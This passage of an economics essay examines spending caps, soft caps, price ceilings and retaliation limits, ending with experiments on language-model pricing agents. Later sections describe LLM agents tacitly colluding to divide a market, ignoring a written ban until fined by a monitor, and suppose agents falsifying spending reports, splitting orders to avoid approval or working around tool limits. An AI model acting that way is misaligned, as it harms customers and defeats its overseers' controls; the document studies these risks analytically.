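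In a lottery contest, two players who value the prize at 10 and 6 spend 2.34 and 1.41, or 3.75 together. A cap of 2 forces the stronger player to spend less. The weaker player responds by spending more, but only 1.46, so the total falls to 3.46. Even without a cap, any spending gives the weaker player some chance of winning, so the cap has much less discouragement to remove.

### What people did in capped contests

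Llorente-Saguer and colleagues also tested the theory on 240 people, mainly students, at the University of Bonn. The prize was worth 180 Talers, the experiment's currency, to the stronger player in each pair and 60 to the weaker one. Some participants had a bid limit of 29, others 53, and others 200, which shouldn't restrict anyone. They played 40 rounds against changing opponents and switched roles halfway through. The table gives average bids in the later rounds of each role, where a coin toss settled ties.

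| Limit | Stronger: predicted | Stronger: observed | Weaker: predicted | Weaker: observed | Total: predicted | Total: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 40.0 | 45.7 |
| 53 | 30.0 | 35.2 | 10.0 | 17.5 | 40.0 | 52.8 |
| 29 | 29.0 | 25.2 | 29.0 | 20.2 | 58.0 | 45.4 |

In line with the theory, the limit of 29 encouraged the weaker players. But they bid less than predicted, and the stronger players reduced their bids more than predicted. The two changes cancelled out, so the total was almost the same as without an effective cap.

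Part of the gap between the predicted and observed totals comes from the experiment's design. In theory, everyone should bid 29, the highest bid allowed, so any mistake lowers the total. A weaker player who matched a rival's bid of 29 would gain just 1 Taler on average, a small reward for bidding almost half the prize's value. Weaker players bid nothing about 22% of the time. With a cap of 25, they would gain an average of 5 Talers from matching a rival's bid of 25, and the predicted total would still be higher than without a cap, 50 instead of 40.

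Banning every bid above 29 left total spending unchanged, so the experiment doesn't support the common expectation of a large fall either. The ban did make the contest more even, as the average payoffs imply that the stronger players won about 78% of the time with a limit of 200 and 65% with a limit of 29.

The limit of 53 produced the highest total effort of the three rules, although the theory predicted no change. Llorente-Saguer and colleagues had only six independent groups under each rule and found no statistically significant difference between any two totals, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

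The experiment also tested a second way to help the weaker player, which was to let it win most ties. With a limit of 53 and a five-in-six chance of the weaker player winning a tie, the theory predicts that weaker players will bid 47 on average and that the tougher competition will lead stronger players to bid 33, for a total of 80. In the experiment, both bid 26 on average, for a total of 52. Rules that help the weaker player may therefore discourage the stronger one more than the theory predicts.

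### When players can pay to exceed the limit

The caps discussed so far have all been hard limits. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, a 2006 comment on Che and Gale's paper, Kaplan and Wettstein pointed out that many real caps are not, because competitors can exceed them and pay a penalty or find a more expensive way to get a similar result. After the 1999 Israeli election, the winning candidate's party paid a $3.2 million fine for raising $1.2 million in violation of campaign finance laws. The University of Oregon obeyed the rules on recruiting student athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room.

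Suppose lobbyists can bid above the $2 limit, but each dollar above it costs them $2. A bid of x dollars, where x is more than 2, then costs 2 + 2(x − 2), or 2x − 2. The weaker lobbyist won't pay more than $6 in total, so the highest bid it will consider falls from $6 to $4. The stronger one has no reason to bid more than $4.

The new equilibrium is easier to find if we treat the lobbyists as choosing how much to pay instead of how much to bid. Both face the same schedule of costs, so whoever pays more also has the higher bid. The contest over payments is therefore the same as before the cap. The stronger lobbyist still pays 3 on average and the weaker one 1.8, and the stronger one still wins 70% of the time. But a payment of 4 now produces a bid of 3, and a payment of 6 produces a bid of 4. Total expected bids fall from 4.8 to about 3.7, and the remaining 1.1 goes to the extra charge.

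| Limit | Expected bids | Expected total cost | Stronger lobbyist wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 4.8 | 70% |
| Hard limit at 2.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 50% |
| Soft cap at 2.9, double cost above it | 4.2 | 4.8 | 70% |
| Hard limit at 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| Soft cap at 2, double cost above it | 3.7 | 4.8 | 70% |

In this model, a soft cap always reduces bids but never changes the players' total costs or chances of winning. The politician is worse off because she receives less. Whether anyone benefits depends on where the extra cost goes. A fine can pay for something useful, but a ban from next year's competition benefits nobody if people value the competition. Student athletes would probably prefer money to a locker room, although Kaplan and Wettstein suggest that the rest of society may prefer the locker room.

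A very steep charge on bids above a limit doesn't work like a hard limit. If every dollar above 2 cost $100, expected bids would be about 2.7, compared with 4.0 under a hard limit of 2. The stronger lobbyist could still win by exceeding the limit by a few thousand dollars, so the weaker one would still give up 40% of the time. This assumes that the politician notices such a small difference. If she treats two bids just above the limit as equal, the steep charge comes close to a hard limit.

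A fixed fine for any excess is different, because even the smallest violation incurs the full fine. If both lobbyists bid 2, the stronger one has an even chance of winning 10 and gains an expected 5 − 2 = 3. By bidding slightly more, it would win for certain and gain almost 8 before any fine. A fine of 5 that is sure to be imposed removes that advantage, so both bidding 2 is again an equilibrium, as under a hard limit. A designer who wants to lower bids without levelling the contest should therefore choose a smooth charge. A large enough fixed fine levels the contest, which may raise spending.

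### When competitors have different costs

Kaplan and Wettstein assumed that both lobbyists pay the same amount for the same bid. Che and Gale (2006) replied to their comment in *Caps on Political Lobbying*. They accepted the result under that assumption but showed that soft caps can raise total cost when the lobbyists' costs differ. The effect depends on whether the cap reduces the stronger lobbyist's advantage.

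Suppose two lobbyists both value the prize at 6, but one is better at raising money. Each dollar contributed costs the stronger lobbyist 50 cents' worth of effort and the weaker one a full dollar's worth, so the weaker lobbyist will bid up to 6. When the two value the prize equally, Che and Gale's formula sets the expected total cost equal to the stronger lobbyist's cost of matching the weaker one's highest worthwhile bid. Bidding 6 would cost the stronger lobbyist 3, so the expected total cost is 3.

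With a soft cap at 2 and a fine of one dollar for every dollar above it, a lobbyist who bids 4 has to raise 4 for the politician and 2 for the fine. That costs the weaker lobbyist 6, so 4 is its highest worthwhile bid. The stronger lobbyist can raise the same money for 3. The total cost stays at 3, because the stronger lobbyist also finds it easier to raise money for the fine.

Some penalties, such as time in prison, hurt both lobbyists equally, however good they are at raising money. Suppose each dollar above 2 brings a penalty as bad for both lobbyists as losing a dollar's worth of effort. The weaker lobbyist again stops at 4. For the stronger lobbyist, a bid of 4 now costs 2 in fund-raising and 2 in penalties, so the total cost rises to 4.

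| | Expected bids | Expected total cost | Weaker fund-raiser wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 4.5 | 3 | 25% |
| Soft cap with a fine | 3.5 | 3 | 25% |
| Soft cap with a non-monetary penalty | 4.0 | 4 | 36% |

Total cost is higher under the non-monetary penalty, but the politician gets less money. Bids fall from 4.5 to 4, and the effort of raising the money falls from 3 to 2.8. Total cost rises because of penalties worth 1.2. These are a real loss to the people who bear them, but a regulator who only wants less money in politics would still achieve that goal.

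A cap on one kind of effort can have a larger effect. Suppose the two players compete for support, which they can gain by spending money or canvassing. The stronger player can buy a unit of support for 0.5 or canvass for it at a cost of 1. The weaker player is bad at raising money, so it only canvasses, also at a cost of 1 per unit. Both still value the prize at 6. Without a cap, the total cost is 3.

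If a cap limits each player to 2 units of bought support, the weaker player is not directly affected. The stronger player can still reach 6 units but has to canvass for four of them, which raises its cost of reaching 6 to 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 5. As a result, the expected total cost rises from 3 to 5, and the weaker player's chance of winning rises from 25% to 47%. Bought support falls from 3 units to about 1.7, so the cap looks successful if only spending on bought support is measured.

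The effect reverses when the weaker player depends on the capped activity. Suppose the stronger player canvasses at a cost of 0.5 per unit, and the weaker one buys support at 1 per unit or canvasses at 2. With a cap of 2 on bought support, the weaker player can afford only 4 units in total. The stronger player can match that for 2, so the total cost falls from 3 to 2. To predict whether diverting effort into other activities will intensify the contest, the designer has to know which player is better at them.

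### Evidence from limits on company contributions

Companies in the United States give to candidates through political action committees (PACs), which collect money from a company's managers, employees and shareholders. Between 1992 and 2008, a PAC could give a candidate at most $5,000 per election, or $10,000 for a primary and general election together. Companies also have many alternatives to campaign contributions, such as lobbying, and no law limits how much they may spend on it.

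Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele (2018), in *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions*, examined 950 large companies over nine election cycles, with lobbying data from 2000 to 2008. They compared companies whose PACs gave a candidate the maximum with companies whose PACs stayed below it. They estimated that companies at the limit spent between $549,000 and $1.6 million more on lobbying per election cycle. Chief executives also gave more of their own money to candidates who had already received the maximum from the company's PAC.

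The direction of this result fits the theory of effort diversion, but diversion alone can't easily explain its size. A company that wanted to give a candidate another $5,000 wouldn't need to spend half a million dollars on lobbying instead. The companies at the limit also include all those that would have given more if allowed, and such companies may lobby heavily for other reasons.

Fremeth and colleagues tried to rule this out by assuming that lobbying would rise smoothly around $10,000 if there were no limit. They found no similar jump in advertising, research spending or dividends, which is some evidence that companies at the limit aren't simply bigger spenders, though they may still be more interested in politics. The limit also never changed during those years, so they couldn't observe the same company before and after a change.

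The study doesn't show whether the limits raised or lowered total political spending, and national figures can't either. Che and Gale note that real spending on congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, after the limits came in, but much else changed in those years. They also mention earlier findings that close races attract larger contributions. This supports one step of their argument, since the cap is supposed to work by making contests closer.

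### When the judge has a favourite

In all the models above, the politician cares only about the contributions, but real politicians usually also have views or voters to consider. Pastine and Pastine (2009), in *Caps on Political Contributions, Monetary Penalties and Politician Preferences*, point out why this difference matters for American law. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces the limits, imposed fines in 600 cases between 2003 and 2008, averaging about $31,000. Criminal prosecutions were rare. If fines were the only penalty and politicians had no preferences, the 2006 exchange would imply that the limits had no effect on policy or on lobbyists' total costs.

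When the politician prefers one of the two lobbyists, they no longer need to give the same amount to win. In *Soft Money and Campaign Finance Reform*, Pastine and Pastine (2013) study "soft money", which lobbyists can give to outside groups without limit to get around the cap. The politician values it less than direct contributions because she can't control how the groups spend it.

Take the lobbyists with values of 10 and 6 again, and suppose the politician prefers the policy of the weaker one. The stronger lobbyist has to offer her at least 3 more than its rival to change her mind. Each dollar of soft money is worth 50 cents to her, so giving above the cap costs double. Pastine and Pastine measure the influence of money by how often she chooses the policy that she would have rejected without contributions. Their formulas give these results:

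| Cap on direct contributions | Politician chooses the policy she dislikes | Expected total spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 7.8 |
| 8 | 61% | 8.4 |
| 4 | 41% | 5.6 |
| 0 (a full ban) | 53% | 6.1 |

With a cap of 4, the favoured lobbyist never needs to spend more than 4, so it pays no extra. Its rival can need to spend up to 7 to overcome the politician's preference, so it often pays double. The cap therefore makes it harder for the rival to buy the decision, but no harder for the favoured lobbyist to prevent that.

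Under a full ban, the favoured lobbyist also has to use soft money, which cancels part of its advantage. The politician therefore chooses the policy she dislikes more often than she does under the cap of 4. The cap that minimises influence also depends on how useful the outside groups' spending is to the politician. If a dollar of soft money were worth 67 cents to her instead of 50, that cap would rise from 4 to 5.5, because the favoured lobbyist would bid higher before giving up.

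The cap of 8 raises total spending from 7.8 to 8.4 but makes the politician less likely to act against her own view. It reduces the stronger lobbyist's advantage, so the weaker one bids more. A regulator who judged this cap only by total spending would therefore drop it despite its benefit to policy. These results assume that both lobbyists know how strongly the politician feels. They also treat her own preference as the right standard, though voters may sometimes want money to influence her decision.

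### Which result applies to a real contest

Suppose a research foundation thinks applicants spend too much time on proposals for a large grant, so it limits every proposal to ten pages. The page limit is hard because the website rejects longer files. But applicants also care about quality, and they can still spend a month rewriting the ten pages or hire a consultant, so the page limit is a soft cap on effort.

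If large universities with many staff were best at writing long proposals, the page limit reduces their advantage. Smaller universities may then start to compete seriously, and total effort can rise. But if the large universities also have the best consultants, the limit can widen their lead and discourage the rest. The foundation could learn a good deal by asking past applicants what they would do with the time they saved.

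How the foundation chooses among good proposals also matters. If reviewers reliably pick the best one, a slightly better proposal is enough to win, and a weak applicant has good reason to give up. When luck plays a part in which strong proposals win, weaker applicants were probably trying already, so a limit is more likely to reduce total effort. A foundation that draws lots among all proposals above a modest standard removes most of the reason to polish them further, without limiting any particular kind of effort.

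Baseball's luxury tax, a monetary charge that grows with a team's excess spending on salaries, is closer to Kaplan and Wettstein's model. Their theory predicts lower salaries, but no change in the teams' total costs or in which team tends to win. A rich team that can pay salaries more easily can also pay the tax more easily. The prediction is less reliable when teams can also win through scouting and training, which the tax doesn't cover. The outcome then depends on whether rich teams are better at those too.

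## How players use the limit itself

In a contest, a cap changes how much it is worth spending to win. Players who know a limit can also plan around it by stopping just short of it, settling on it as a common price, switching to something it doesn't cover, or cheating more boldly because the limit restrains whoever would punish them.

### Gathering just inside a threshold

Suppose a company's purchasing agents can spend up to $200 without approval, and its records show many purchases just under $200 and few just over. The agents may be deliberately keeping their orders under the limit, but shops also often charge $199. To tell the difference, the company needs to know how many purchases would have been just under $200 without the rule.

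Economists use tax records to estimate how many people pile up at a threshold, which they call bunching. Suppose a country taxes income at 20% up to $50,000 and at 40% above that. Researchers sort taxpayers into bands $1,000 wide and draw a smooth curve through the bands well away from the threshold. The curve predicts how many people would be at the threshold if the rate didn't change there. If it predicts 1,000 people in each nearby band and the band at the threshold actually holds 3,500, the estimated bunching is 2,500 people.

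The extra 2,500 people would fill two and a half bands above the threshold, so those who cut back most would otherwise have earned about $52,500 and gave up about 5% of that. The amount they keep of each further dollar fell from 80 cents to 60, a drop of 25%. Dividing 5 by 25 gives an elasticity of 0.2, which means income falls by about 0.2% for each 1% fall in the share people keep.

A kink is a threshold where the rate changes, as with the charge per boat above a fleet's cap. At a notch, the whole bill jumps, as with a fixed fine. If the country instead kept the 20% rate and charged a $1,000 fee to anyone earning over $50,000, someone earning $51,000 would be $200 worse off than someone earning $50,000. Nobody should choose an income between $50,000 and $51,250. Taxpayers who remain in that range either can't adjust their income or haven't noticed the fee, so counting them helps researchers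 estimate how many people would respond if they could.

In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) applied the kink method to American tax returns and found clear bunching at the first kink of the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. Tax evasion could explain this, because self-employed people report their own income and may change the report instead of their work. A software agent that reports its own spending could likewise change the report instead of the spending.

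Software agents that have a reason to avoid approval should bunch more sharply than taxpayers, because an agent usually knows its running total exactly and can split a $300 order into two of $150 in seconds. This precision also helps the company, which can give some agents a limit of $150 and others $200 and see whether the cluster of purchases moves with the limit. If it does, shop prices can't explain the cluster.

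### When the maximum becomes the price

When many sellers charge the legal maximum price, the cap may or may not be holding prices down. Suppose a state forbids banks to charge more than 18% interest on credit cards. If competition would lead banks to charge 20%, the cap keeps the rate at 18% and customers gain. If competition would lead them to charge 15% but they all charge 18% anyway, the cap isn't holding their rates down.

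One explanation for the second case is that the ceiling has become a focal point, a value that players settle on without an agreement because it stands out. Banks that want high rates but can't discuss them have to guess what the others will charge. If one charges 16% and another charges 19%, the bank with the higher rate loses customers. With a ceiling, they can all make the same obvious guess. When sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, economists call it tacit collusion.

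Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, looked for tacit collusion at price ceilings in the American credit card market of the 1980s. Most issuers faced a state ceiling on interest rates, and well over half charged exactly that rate. Knittel and Stango used a statistical model to separate banks held down by a ceiling from banks that tacitly colluded by matching a ceiling they could profitably undercut. They concluded that such collusion was common in the early 1980s but became harder to sustain by the end of the decade as the market became national.

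Their comparison between states supports this. According to the summary in *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?* (Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan, 2024), the gap between card rates and the banks' cost of funds was larger in states with relatively tight ceilings than in states with none. If the ceilings had only restrained banks, the gap should have been smaller. In 1987 a Michigan citizens' group also complained that nearly all card issuers in the state, including the ten largest, charged the maximum of 18%, while smaller banks said they made profits at 15% or less.

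Card rates bunched strongly at 18% in Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan's data. The data cover 4,629 quarterly reports from about 200 banks a year between 1975 and 1982. In 54% of the reports, the highest and lowest card rates were both exactly 18%.

But the same data cast doubt on whether the ceiling caused this. Personal loans had the same ceilings, yet their rates varied more between banks and followed the cost of funds. Banks whose lowest card rate was already below the ceiling also didn't cut that rate when interest rates fell unexpectedly. Something besides the ceiling was therefore weakening competition in cards, perhaps the small number of dominant banks that the card networks had originally licensed. The 18% figure may also predate its use as a ceiling. Bank of America planned to charge 1.5% a month, or 18% a year, on its first card in 1958, so banks may have been following an industry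 custom. Another explanation, from Livshits and colleagues, is that banks lacked the technology to set different rates for different customers.

Laboratory experiments can identify cause more cleanly because the experimenter decides which markets have a ceiling. An early test, *Price ceilings as focal points?* (2009), rejected the focal-point explanation and found lower prices in markets with a ceiling than in those without. Engelmann and Müller (2011), in *Collusion through price ceilings?*, suspected that the earlier experiments had made collusion too difficult, so they designed their markets to make a focal-point effect as likely as possible. They still found none. Collusion was equally rare with and without a ceiling, and prices were close to those predicted for sellers who compete in a single round. They suggest that economists may need to reinterpret the field studies.

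Two further field studies point the other way. ZEW's *The Impact of Maximum Markup Regulation on Prices* studies a government's repeal of limits on markups for most fruit and vegetables. After the repeal, wholesale and retail prices fell significantly compared with those of five products that the limits had never covered. This is good evidence that the limits had raised prices, though not necessarily by giving sellers a focal point. A markup limit of 20%, for example, also gives a shop less reason to bargain with its wholesaler, because the shop can earn up to 20 cents on produce that costs it $1 and up to 30 cents on produce that costs it $1.50.

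The other study compared petrol prices in eight Canadian cities between 1999 and 2007. The Knowledge Problem blog post *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* quotes its finding that price ceilings were associated with higher prices. The researchers offered focal points as a possible reason but said they couldn't confirm collusion without data on individual firms.

A ceiling on its own probably doesn't make competing sellers collude, but it may help sellers who are already close to colluding choose a price. The laboratory results are better evidence on the first point than on the second, because participants in an experiment have only hours to learn about each other, while the card issuers had years.

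The nearest test with software agents is a simulated electricity market. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) modelled the British market of 2018 with 60 generating companies. One company, or one group acting as a single company, learned by trial and error what to bid, while the rest bid their costs. With a price cap of £600 per megawatt-hour, the largest groups pushed the average price to between £170 and £220. With a cap of £150, the average stayed between about £60 and £80 whatever the group's size. The largest group often bid the maximum under both caps, but the average price stayed below the cap. This shows that a cap can restrain one powerful learner, but with only one learner in the market, the simulation couldn't test whether a cap helps several coordinate.

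Language-model agents could be more prone to this than earlier pricing programs, because they are trained on what people write about prices and two copies of one model may choose the same number. Fish and colleagues ran experiments in which each agent's instructions state a price ceiling, and Garra (2026) repeated them with a cheaper model in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Garra did not vary the ceiling, so the results can't show how it affected prices. A direct test would run the same agents with the ceiling at several levels and check whether prices move with it.

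### Switching to what the limit leaves out

Sports leagues limit what clubs may spend on players, but clubs want to win, and a salary is only one way to attract a good player. Kaplan and Wettstein list several others. American football's cap covers salaries, so many teams offered signing bonuses, lump sums that a player gets for agreeing to a contract. Ice hockey had two caps, with a luxury tax on salaries between them, and allowed signing bonuses as a way to exceed the upper one. When English football had a maximum wage, clubs handed players cash in brown envelopes, according to people in the game.

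When a capped player switches to a substitute, the substitute's extra cost works like the charge in a soft cap. Suppose a club can improve its chances by the same amount by spending either $1 million on salaries or $1.3 million on better training facilities. A ban on further salary spending then works like a 30% tax on it, and the club will keep improving as long as another improvement of that size is worth more than $1.3 million.

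The substitute also limits how much a real tax can achieve. If the league sets a luxury tax of 20%, the club pays it, because the $1.2 million tax costs less than the facilities. At 50%, the club builds facilities instead. Raising the tax to 110% has no further effect, because the club already avoids the tax. If tax revenue falls to zero, the league might think the clubs have stopped competing, when they have only moved their spending to facilities.

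In practice, substitutes usually become less effective as a club uses more of them. A second training ground helps less than the first, so a higher tax still has some effect. Some substitutes only delay the limit's effect. The NFL spreads a signing bonus evenly over the contract, up to five years, when counting it against the cap. A $20 million bonus on a four-year contract therefore counts for $5 million each year. The club can spend more than the cap this season but has less room in the next three.

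The examples show that clubs found substitutes for restricted spending, but not how much of it they shifted. Measuring that would require figures for everything a club does to win, including payments it hides.

This result should carry over to software agents more reliably than the focal-point effect, because it requires only one agent that looks for other ways to reach its goal. Suppose a company limits an agent to 50 web searches a day because searches cost money. The agent may instead open pages directly and follow their links, which could cost more in computing time. A sports club can find workarounds anywhere, but an agent has only the tools and permissions that someone gave it, so the company can put a price on the whole job, including computing time, instead of limiting one tool. That works well for expenses that a computer records but poorly for burdens on other people, such as the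 time staff spend answering questions from an agent that has run out of searches.

### Limits on retaliation

Players who meet repeatedly can enforce cooperation without a designer. Suppose two players each earn 3 in every round when both cooperate. A player who cheats earns 5 in that round, but the other then refuses to cooperate, so both earn 1 in every later round. Each player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ is below 1 and can represent impatience or the chance of another round.

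Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 5 now plus P in every later round, where P is the payoff under punishment, for a total of 5 + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore worth at least as much when

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − P)

With P = 1, the discount factor has to be at least 0.5. If a rule limits how harshly players may retaliate, so that P rises to 2, the threat is weaker and the discount factor has to be at least two thirds.

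| Payoff under punishment | Discount factor needed | Average number of rounds, if δ is the chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 3 | Cooperation impossible | – |

The calculation is the same whether the players are neighbours sharing a well or companies fixing prices. A limit on retaliation makes both kinds of cooperation harder, and whether that is good depends on who the cooperation harms.

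A limit can also reduce the gain from cheating. A minimum price, for example, stops sellers from starting a price war, but also from undercutting each other by much. If the minimum raises P to 2 and lowers the payoff from cheating to 4, the discount factor needed is (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 0.5, the same as with no limit.

Even a cap on the harmful activity itself can weaken threats. Suppose the two fishing fleets informally keep to 7.5 boats each, and each catches 112.5 crates per season. A fleet that cheats does best with 11.25 boats and catches about 126.6 crates, after which both fleets go back to 10 boats and catch 100 each. The agreement holds if δ is at least 0.53. Then the government caps each fleet at 9 boats. A cheating fleet now catches 121.5 crates, but the fleets can then retaliate with at most 9 boats each, which leaves each with 108. The agreement now holds only if δ is at least 0.67.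 If δ is 0.6, the lowest equal number the fleets can sustain is 7.8 boats each, so the cap slightly raises total fishing, from 15 boats to 15.6.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* that pricing algorithms rely on such threats. They had programs set prices against each other using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, the other responded by temporarily cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

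Short punishments are more sensitive to a limit. In the example above, two rounds of punishment at a payoff of 1 deter cheating if δ is at least 0.62. If the limit raises that payoff to 2, two rounds are never enough, and three are enough only if δ is at least 0.81.

But *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which repeated this kind of test, suggests that apparent punishment may just be the programs drifting back to their usual price after any disturbance. When the researchers held one program's price permanently just above the competitive level, the other cut its price too little and lost most of its customers. A program with a deliberate punishment strategy should have done better. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) likewise finds that Q-learning firms can lock in high prices in a way that tests for punishment do not detect.

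According to *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024), Brown and MacKay recommend banning pricing algorithms that respond to competitors' prices. Algorithms that ignore those prices can't retaliate, so the ban should lower prices that depend on threats. Yet the paper also reports prices that look collusive among algorithms that ignore their rivals' prices.

For example, in the two-seller market described earlier, each seller earns 10 if both charge high and 6 if both charge low, while a seller who undercuts earns 15 and leaves the other with 2. Suppose each seller's program tries both prices once and then keeps the one that earned more. If both programs try the high price first, they earn 10 and then 6, so both keep charging high. Neither ever records the 15 it could have earned by undercutting. If one program tries the high price first and the other tries the low price first, each earns 15 when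 it charges low and 2 when it charges high, so both settle on the low price. Neither case involves threats, so banning retaliation would make no difference, but making the programs experiment at different times would.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, cites studies in which Q-learning programs that experiment enough don't collude, and others in which collusion breaks down when trained programs move to a different market. It also finds little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices. Results for Q-learning should therefore be applied to other software with caution, although the risk of collusion isn't confined to one kind of market. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) found that learning agents in simulated electricity markets sometimes kept prices above the competitive level without any instruction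 to collude.

Experiments with language-model agents provide more direct evidence that threats affect pricing. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, as Garra describes them, two agents set prices for 300 rounds and wrote down their plans after each one. The researchers returned some finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with text about wanting to avoid a price war. The agent then set significantly higher prices. If such agents keep prices up partly to avoid a price war, a rule that made price wars milder could encourage them to compete. Garra's repetition with a different model produced prices much closer to the competitive level, so the effect may be much stronger in some models than in others.

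Limits that remove the threat of retaliation can also undermine cooperation that people want. Suppose two companies' agents take turns using a shared computer, and if one hogs it, the other can later refuse to make room. A guardrail that requires every agent to grant all valid requests would remove that threat. An agent could then hog the computer without losing access in later rounds, so the company that added the guardrail would need another way to discourage hogging.

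### Trading halts

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far in a day, to give people time to think. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, described how this rule could itself push prices down far enough to trigger a halt. Economists now call this the magnet effect.

Suppose a trader has to sell some shares by the evening. She expects to get 50 cents more per share by selling slowly than by selling at once, but to lose $5 per share if a halt leaves her holding them overnight. She will sell at once when the chance of a halt is above 10%. Her sale lowers the price and makes a halt more likely, so another trader, who would have waited until the chance was 12%, may sell too.

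China's experience in January 2016 looks like an extreme example. Under a new rule, a 5% fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On both 4 and 7 January, the index fell 5%, trading stopped, and within minutes of reopening the fall reached 7%. The authorities then suspended the rule. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stopped trading on four days in March 2020, but the fall never reached the next threshold of 13%. The gap between the first and second thresholds was six percentage points in the United States and only two in China, so American traders probably had less fear of being trapped.

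These cases can't show whether the rule sped up the fall, because bad news can drive prices down quickly with or without one. Studies of limits on individual shares disagree. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, found that prices in Taiwan rose faster as they approached the upper limit. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to a short auction instead of a long stop. This difference fits the theory, since traders who can soon trade again have little reason to hurry.

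Many traders are already programs, so this result applies almost directly to them. Other agents should behave similarly when a shared limit can suddenly stop them all. If a company suspends all its agents once their joint spending reaches $10,000, an agent with an urgent purchase has a reason to make it early, just as agents rush to claim a shared budget. Slowing purchases gradually as spending rises, or keeping a small reserve for urgent ones, would give the agent less reason to hurry.

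## Enforcement experiments with language-model agents

The deterrence condition assumes that a player compares a gain with a likely loss. A language model learned most of its behaviour from human writing, so it may not make that comparison, or may make it only when given explicit numbers. Researchers have tested this by putting several models into a simulated market or game, adding a rule or a sanction, and recording what changes.

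### A written ban and a ladder of fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written rule to sanctions in a market of two firms, each run by a language model. Both firms can make products A and B. Firm 1 makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2's costs are reversed. In each round the agents choose how much of each product to make, without talking to each other. They see up to 30 earlier rounds, keep notes on their plans, and have instructions to maximise long-run profit.

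The market copies a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the agents tended to divide the market between them. The price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms made. If each firm chooses the quantities that earn it the most given what the other makes, it makes about 47 units of the product that costs it less to produce and 27 of the other. The price is then $63.30 and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and leaves the other product to its rival, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800 a round, or $356 more.

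Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market 90 times with no rule, 90 times with a written ban, and 90 times with sanctions. The ban was a notice in each agent's prompt, and agents that ignored it faced no penalty. The notice prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting output to raise prices, and it stated that someone might monitor the agents' decisions.

In the runs with sanctions, an ordinary program checked the market for signs of collusion and moved offenders up a ladder:

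- A firm first gets a public warning, which costs it nothing.
- If the signs persist, it pays a fine of 35% of its profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of $200.
- As a last resort, the program suspends the firm for a fixed period, such as five rounds, in which it can't produce anything.

Warnings expire, and a firm that completes two rounds without a violation earns a credit that lowers its fine by one level. Before every decision, each agent reads a notice with its own status, its rival's status, the penalties and advice on how to return to good standing.

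A 35% fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. By the deterrence condition, this fine cancels the $356 gain only if a firm pays it in at least 56% of the rounds in which it divides the market. A 100% fine cancels the gain if the firm pays it in 20% of those rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

| | No rule | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
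| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs rated 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the other two. Sanctions lowered the average rating in all six pairings. If sanctions had no effect, all six ratings would move in the same direction by chance once in 32 times. The written ban had no consistent effect, lowering the rating of the Grok pair from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising that of the GPT-5 Mini pair from 2.93 to 3.60.

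The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across the 90 runs, with at least one sanction in 81 of them. The agents therefore didn't work out in advance that collusion wouldn't pay, and many seem to have changed course only after a warning or a fine.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices. Agents under sanctions got new feedback every round, including the advice to make more of both products, while agents under the ban read the same text each time. The researchers had tried several versions of the sanctions and kept one that reduced severe ratings, but they used a single fixed text for the ban. A fourth condition, with the same notices but no fines, would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

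### Whether the sanctions lowered prices

The ratings combine two measures, concentration and specialisation, based on how far each exceeds its value in the competitive equilibrium. Concentration is 0.5 when the firms sell equal amounts of a product and 1 when one firm sells all of it. Specialisation is 0 when a firm makes equal amounts of both products and 1 when it makes only one. With the costs above, a run is rated severe if either firm puts more than about 84% of its output into one product. The ratings don't measure prices, even though customers care about collusion because it raises them.

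The program that imposed the sanctions checked for four signs: concentration, specialisation, sudden changes in the same direction, and quantities that stayed too similar for too long. The sanctions therefore penalised the firms for the same features that determined the rating. A lower rating shows that the agents responded to the penalties, which had been in doubt, but not that customers gained.

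The difference matters in this market. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents in Lin's experiment often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The table shows the effect on prices.

| Each firm makes | Price | Profit per firm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
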